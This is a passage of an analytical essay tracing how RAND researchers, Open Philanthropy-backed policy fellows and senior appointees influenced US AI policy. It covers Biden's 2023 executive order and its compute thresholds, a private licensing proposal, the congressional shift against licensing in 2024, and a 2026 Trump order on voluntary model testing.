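| Create a safe harbour in which companies can share safety problems | Sets up an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure | Very weak |
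| Make gene-synthesis companies check their customers | Encourages companies to screen orders and customers | Partial |
| Screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Makes federally funded researchers buy from companies that screen; sets no length | Partial |

The order left out Alstott's most demanding idea, an outside review that could delay a model's release. The biosecurity sections also had sources besides RAND, since the order required officials to build on existing government guidance. The order's rule on cloud customers extended an order that President Trump had signed in January 2021.

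The best match is the figure of 10^26. Other figures were possible, and the European Union later chose 10^25. But Alstott described 10^26 as several times more than anyone had used to train an AI system, so another official wanting a round number just above the largest existing models might have picked it too.

The thresholds for clusters are much further apart. The order covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, could do about 10^15 in the number format then common for training, so a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of them. That is ten times Alstott's threshold and 100 times Matheny's. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size could reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days, while one with 10,000 chips would need about four months. Under the order, a company could therefore train a reportable model without having a reportable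 cluster. Even if RAND supplied the threshold for training, someone else may have supplied the one for clusters.

### RAND's part in the drafting

The strongest claim about RAND is that its staff wrote some of the order. Cruz's letter cites a December 2023 Politico report that Alstott and colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Cruz says a RAND spokesperson described the help more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These accounts could all be true if Alstott and others, rather than Matheny, did the work.

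Cruz opposed the order, and most of his letter is about alleged censorship. He also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic. RAND's drafts aren't public, and neither are dated White House drafts that would show what changed after RAND's arrived. No official who wrote section 4.2 has publicly explained the choice of 10^26. In his remark, Matheny didn't identify the analyses or the parts of the order they informed. It is unclear whether the White House asked RAND for help or RAND offered it.

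The order itself is easier to explain without RAND. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden's cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings, and that a session to finalise the order, scheduled for 30 minutes, lasted 70. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which gave him "plenty more to worry about", Reed said in another Fortune article (2023). ABC News reported that Barack Obama discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June and consulted company leaders, campaigners and academics to inform the administration's approach.

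Other researchers were sending advice too. The White House had asked for public comments on AI in May. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank with several Open Philanthropy grants, replied with *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023), which made proposals for the most advanced models.

RAND probably influenced some of the details in section 4 of the order, but the order would probably have been issued anyway. If the report about the drafts is right, RAND's influence depended on both research and access. Alstott had a detailed scheme and had recently worked in the offices writing the order. None of the published evidence involves a placement fellow.

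### What became of the reporting rules

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* says that Commerce had begun to require reports by 29 January 2024, although it gave the public few details. The White House announced that agencies had met all the order's 90-day deadlines. By then, according to Raul and Mushka's *The US Plans to Lead the Way on Global AI Policy*, some people in Congress and industry wanted to "defang" the order.

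The reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* warned that the bureau had neither the responsibility nor the resources to coordinate a response to what it learned, and that the next administration might overturn the rules. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, within a year of the first reports. But California used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations to define the most advanced models in its 2025 AI safety law, after the officials who wrote the order had left the White House.

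### Alstott's licensing proposal

Six months before the order, Alstott was circulating a much stricter plan. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the contents of the email to Politico and said Alstott wanted privacy because the document wasn't final.

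An unsigned, undated document called *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* is almost certainly this proposal or a version of it. It contains the phrase "constrain the proliferation", which Politico quoted from Alstott's plan, and shares a long stretch of wording with his September testimony, including a warning about "progressively more general intelligence, and other threats not yet conceived". It also links to a scientific paper from April 2023, which fits the date of his email.

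The proposal would have required a licence at each of three stages.

1. Hardware: anyone who gathered more than about 1,000 advanced AI chips would need a licence, and would have to monitor them and report large training runs.
2. Creation: a developer would need a licence for a training run above 10^27 "bit operations", with safeguards against a model that could design weapons or escape as a computer worm.
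3. Proliferation: a developer would need a licence to release the finished model. The conditions would be easier if people could only use it online, because the developer could still fix problems.

Each stage makes the next one enforceable. A developer can hide the training unless officials know where the chips are. Officials have to know about the training because anyone can upload a finished model anonymously in minutes. The document acknowledges that someone could evade the rules by training a model in small segments, and that modifying a published model takes too little computing power to control.

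The 10^27 figure counts bit operations, so it can't be compared directly with the figure RAND used in public, which is a tenth as large. If an operation on a 16-bit number counts as 16 bit operations, as it does under American chip export rules, then 10^27 bit operations are about 6 × 10^25 ordinary ones, a little over half the public figure. Matheny's June testimony and the private document also both used the figures of 1,000 chips and 100 billion parameters. RAND was apparently developing the same scheme in private and in public.

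### From the proposal to the Senate

Alstott's proposal was a paper that spread through personal contacts. If he had published it, more people might have read it, but critics could also have responded to it. If his count is right, dozens of congressional aides had a fairly complete plan before Sam Altman called for licensing in the Senate that May.

Several others soon advocated the idea. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* attributes a licensing proposal to Altman and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. In August, Matheny argued in the Washington Post for overseeing hardware, training and deployment. GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023) explains that he thought a regulator could license large concentrations of chips because so few organisations could afford them.

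The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley launched on 8 September would have created a new body to license work on models like GPT-4, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). Companies would have had to test models before deployment and disclose later failures. Alstott had also wanted one agency to review models for safety. But the senators' plan covered face recognition, which his document doesn't mention, and WIRED's account includes no licence for chips. The overlap is too general to show that one came from the other.

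| Link | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Alstott wrote the proposal | His email, which RAND confirmed; wording shared with his testimony | A signed or dated copy |
| Congressional staff received it | Alstott's own count of about 40 | Their names, offices and replies |
| Staff passed it to senators | None | Memos, emails or a statement from an aide |
| Senators used it in the framework | Both proposed licences and a single agency | Drafts or distinctive shared text |
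| Congress acted on it | None | A licensing law |

There is slightly better evidence that Alstott changed how a senator saw the problem. After Alstott's September testimony, Senator Mitt Romney of Utah said that Alstott and other witnesses had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". In April 2024, Romney and three other senators proposed federal oversight of the most powerful models at the hardware, development and deployment stages, much like Alstott's plan. However, Romney had also heard other witnesses and was evidently worried already.

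One part of the private proposal also resembles something the government later did. Alstott's document suggested that the president track AI hardware, and perhaps training, using section 705 of the Korean War-era Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555), which lets the government demand information from industry. It described this as "a novel, though credible" use of the law. Six months later, the executive order relied on the Act for its reporting rules, and the Institute for Law & AI concludes that section 705 was the main provision involved.

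Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, and had last surveyed AI companies in 1994. Continuous reporting in peacetime was unusual, so the match is better evidence of direct use than the round number 10^26 is. White House lawyers could still have found the provision themselves, because it is an obvious place to look for a power to collect information from companies. The drafts that RAND reportedly sent would probably show who suggested it.

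The Institute for Law & AI also uses Alstott's headings of hardware, creation and proliferation, and reviews several of the same laws. His framework, or a common source, had therefore reached legal researchers as well as congressional staff. The institute concludes that the government could not create a full licensing system without new legislation.

### Fellows who wrote papers

The distinction between people and papers is hard to apply to Open Philanthropy's first fellows, because two-thirds of them went to think tanks. According to Open Philanthropy, Matt O'Shaughnessy, who had just finished a doctorate in machine learning, went to the Carnegie Endowment and researched ways to govern new technologies. Krystal Jackson joined the CyberAI project at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

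Some of the fellows' research might not have existed without the fellowship, so the influence of the people can't be separated from the influence of their papers. A fellow at a think tank can also brief officials in person, as Alstott did from RAND.

Horizon had placed AI fellows at RAND by October 2023. They could have worked on the analyses that Matheny said had informed the order, but nothing on record shows they did. Cruz asked RAND to identify every employee and fellow who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. A full answer would be better evidence of the fellows' role than any of the press reports.

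### Senior appointees

Fellows' lack of seniority is another problem for the claim. According to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*, Reed oversaw national AI policy from the White House. He could settle a dispute between departments or put a question to the president. A fellow would normally have to persuade someone like him to do either.

While at the White House, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan to work on AI policy under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Buchanan ran the CyberAI project at CSET, the Georgetown center Matheny had founded. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on documents the newspaper obtained. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China and became the White House's special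 adviser on AI in June 2023.

Open Philanthropy's grants helped build CSET, where Buchanan worked before he entered government, but the public paid for his time in the White House. He told the Examiner that he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean its donors dictated his views.

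Buchanan, Matheny and Alstott all had much more experience or authority than a typical fellow. Their careers support the view that people carry ideas into policy, but are poor evidence that one-year placements in congressional offices have that effect. A fellowship can still lead to a senior post later, as it did for Lisa Einstein, who became chief AI officer at CISA. The first Horizon fellows had been in their posts little more than a year when Biden signed the order, so it was too early to expect many of them to be that senior.

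### The turn against licensing in 2024

Licensing lost support in Congress within months of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. IBM, Meta and their allies, including the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch, told lawmakers that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House AI task force, said that more of his colleagues now doubted how dangerous advanced AI was. In an April 2024 interview, he called licences for the most advanced models "the wrong path".

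Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, so he did not need a fellow to explain how a model works. Technical knowledge can help a member of Congress see why a risk is serious, but it can also make them more confident in rejecting a rule.

Senator Todd Young hosted a Horizon biosecurity fellow in 2023. By the spring of 2024, he was content with what the government had done on AI, and he thought people became "more comfortable" with those steps as they learned more about AI models. His case is weak evidence against fellows having strong control over their hosts' views, since he is only one senator and his fellow did limited work on AI.

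Without the fellows, Congress might have abandoned licensing sooner, or never considered it seriously. No comparison of offices is available to test this. The timing weighs against the stronger fears of 2023, when critics suggested that a small network could push licensing through while lawmakers weren't paying attention.

The companies' success is some evidence that people matter more than papers, since their lobbyists won over lawmakers through months of personal contact. But the companies had far more money than the fellowship programmes and could return to the same office year after year. They were also asking Congress to do nothing, which is much easier than persuading it to pass a new law.

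### Government testing under a different president

Some of the rejected ideas came back in 2026 under an administration with almost none of the same senior people. By May, Trump's officials were embracing kinds of AI oversight that they had earlier dismissed (Fortune, 2026). In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes some of the order's tasks as similar to those in Biden's order.

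The order's voluntary testing scheme gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the company shares it with other trusted partners. An earlier outline had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final order has no computing power threshold like the one in RAND's testimony. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, also rules out using the part on voluntary testing to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order brought back a weaker version of the outside testing Alstott had called for, without the licences he had proposed.

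The ideas returned after Biden's appointees left, which suggests they did not depend entirely on those people. Papers may explain the return, but companies had also adopted the practice by then. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order as largely extending existing industry practice to more federal agencies. It adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been talking to AI developers about potential threats in the preceding months.

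Some of the staff also stayed. CAISI dates from the Biden administration, and in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it. Its specialists, some of them from TechCongress, were already testing models when the White House became interested again.
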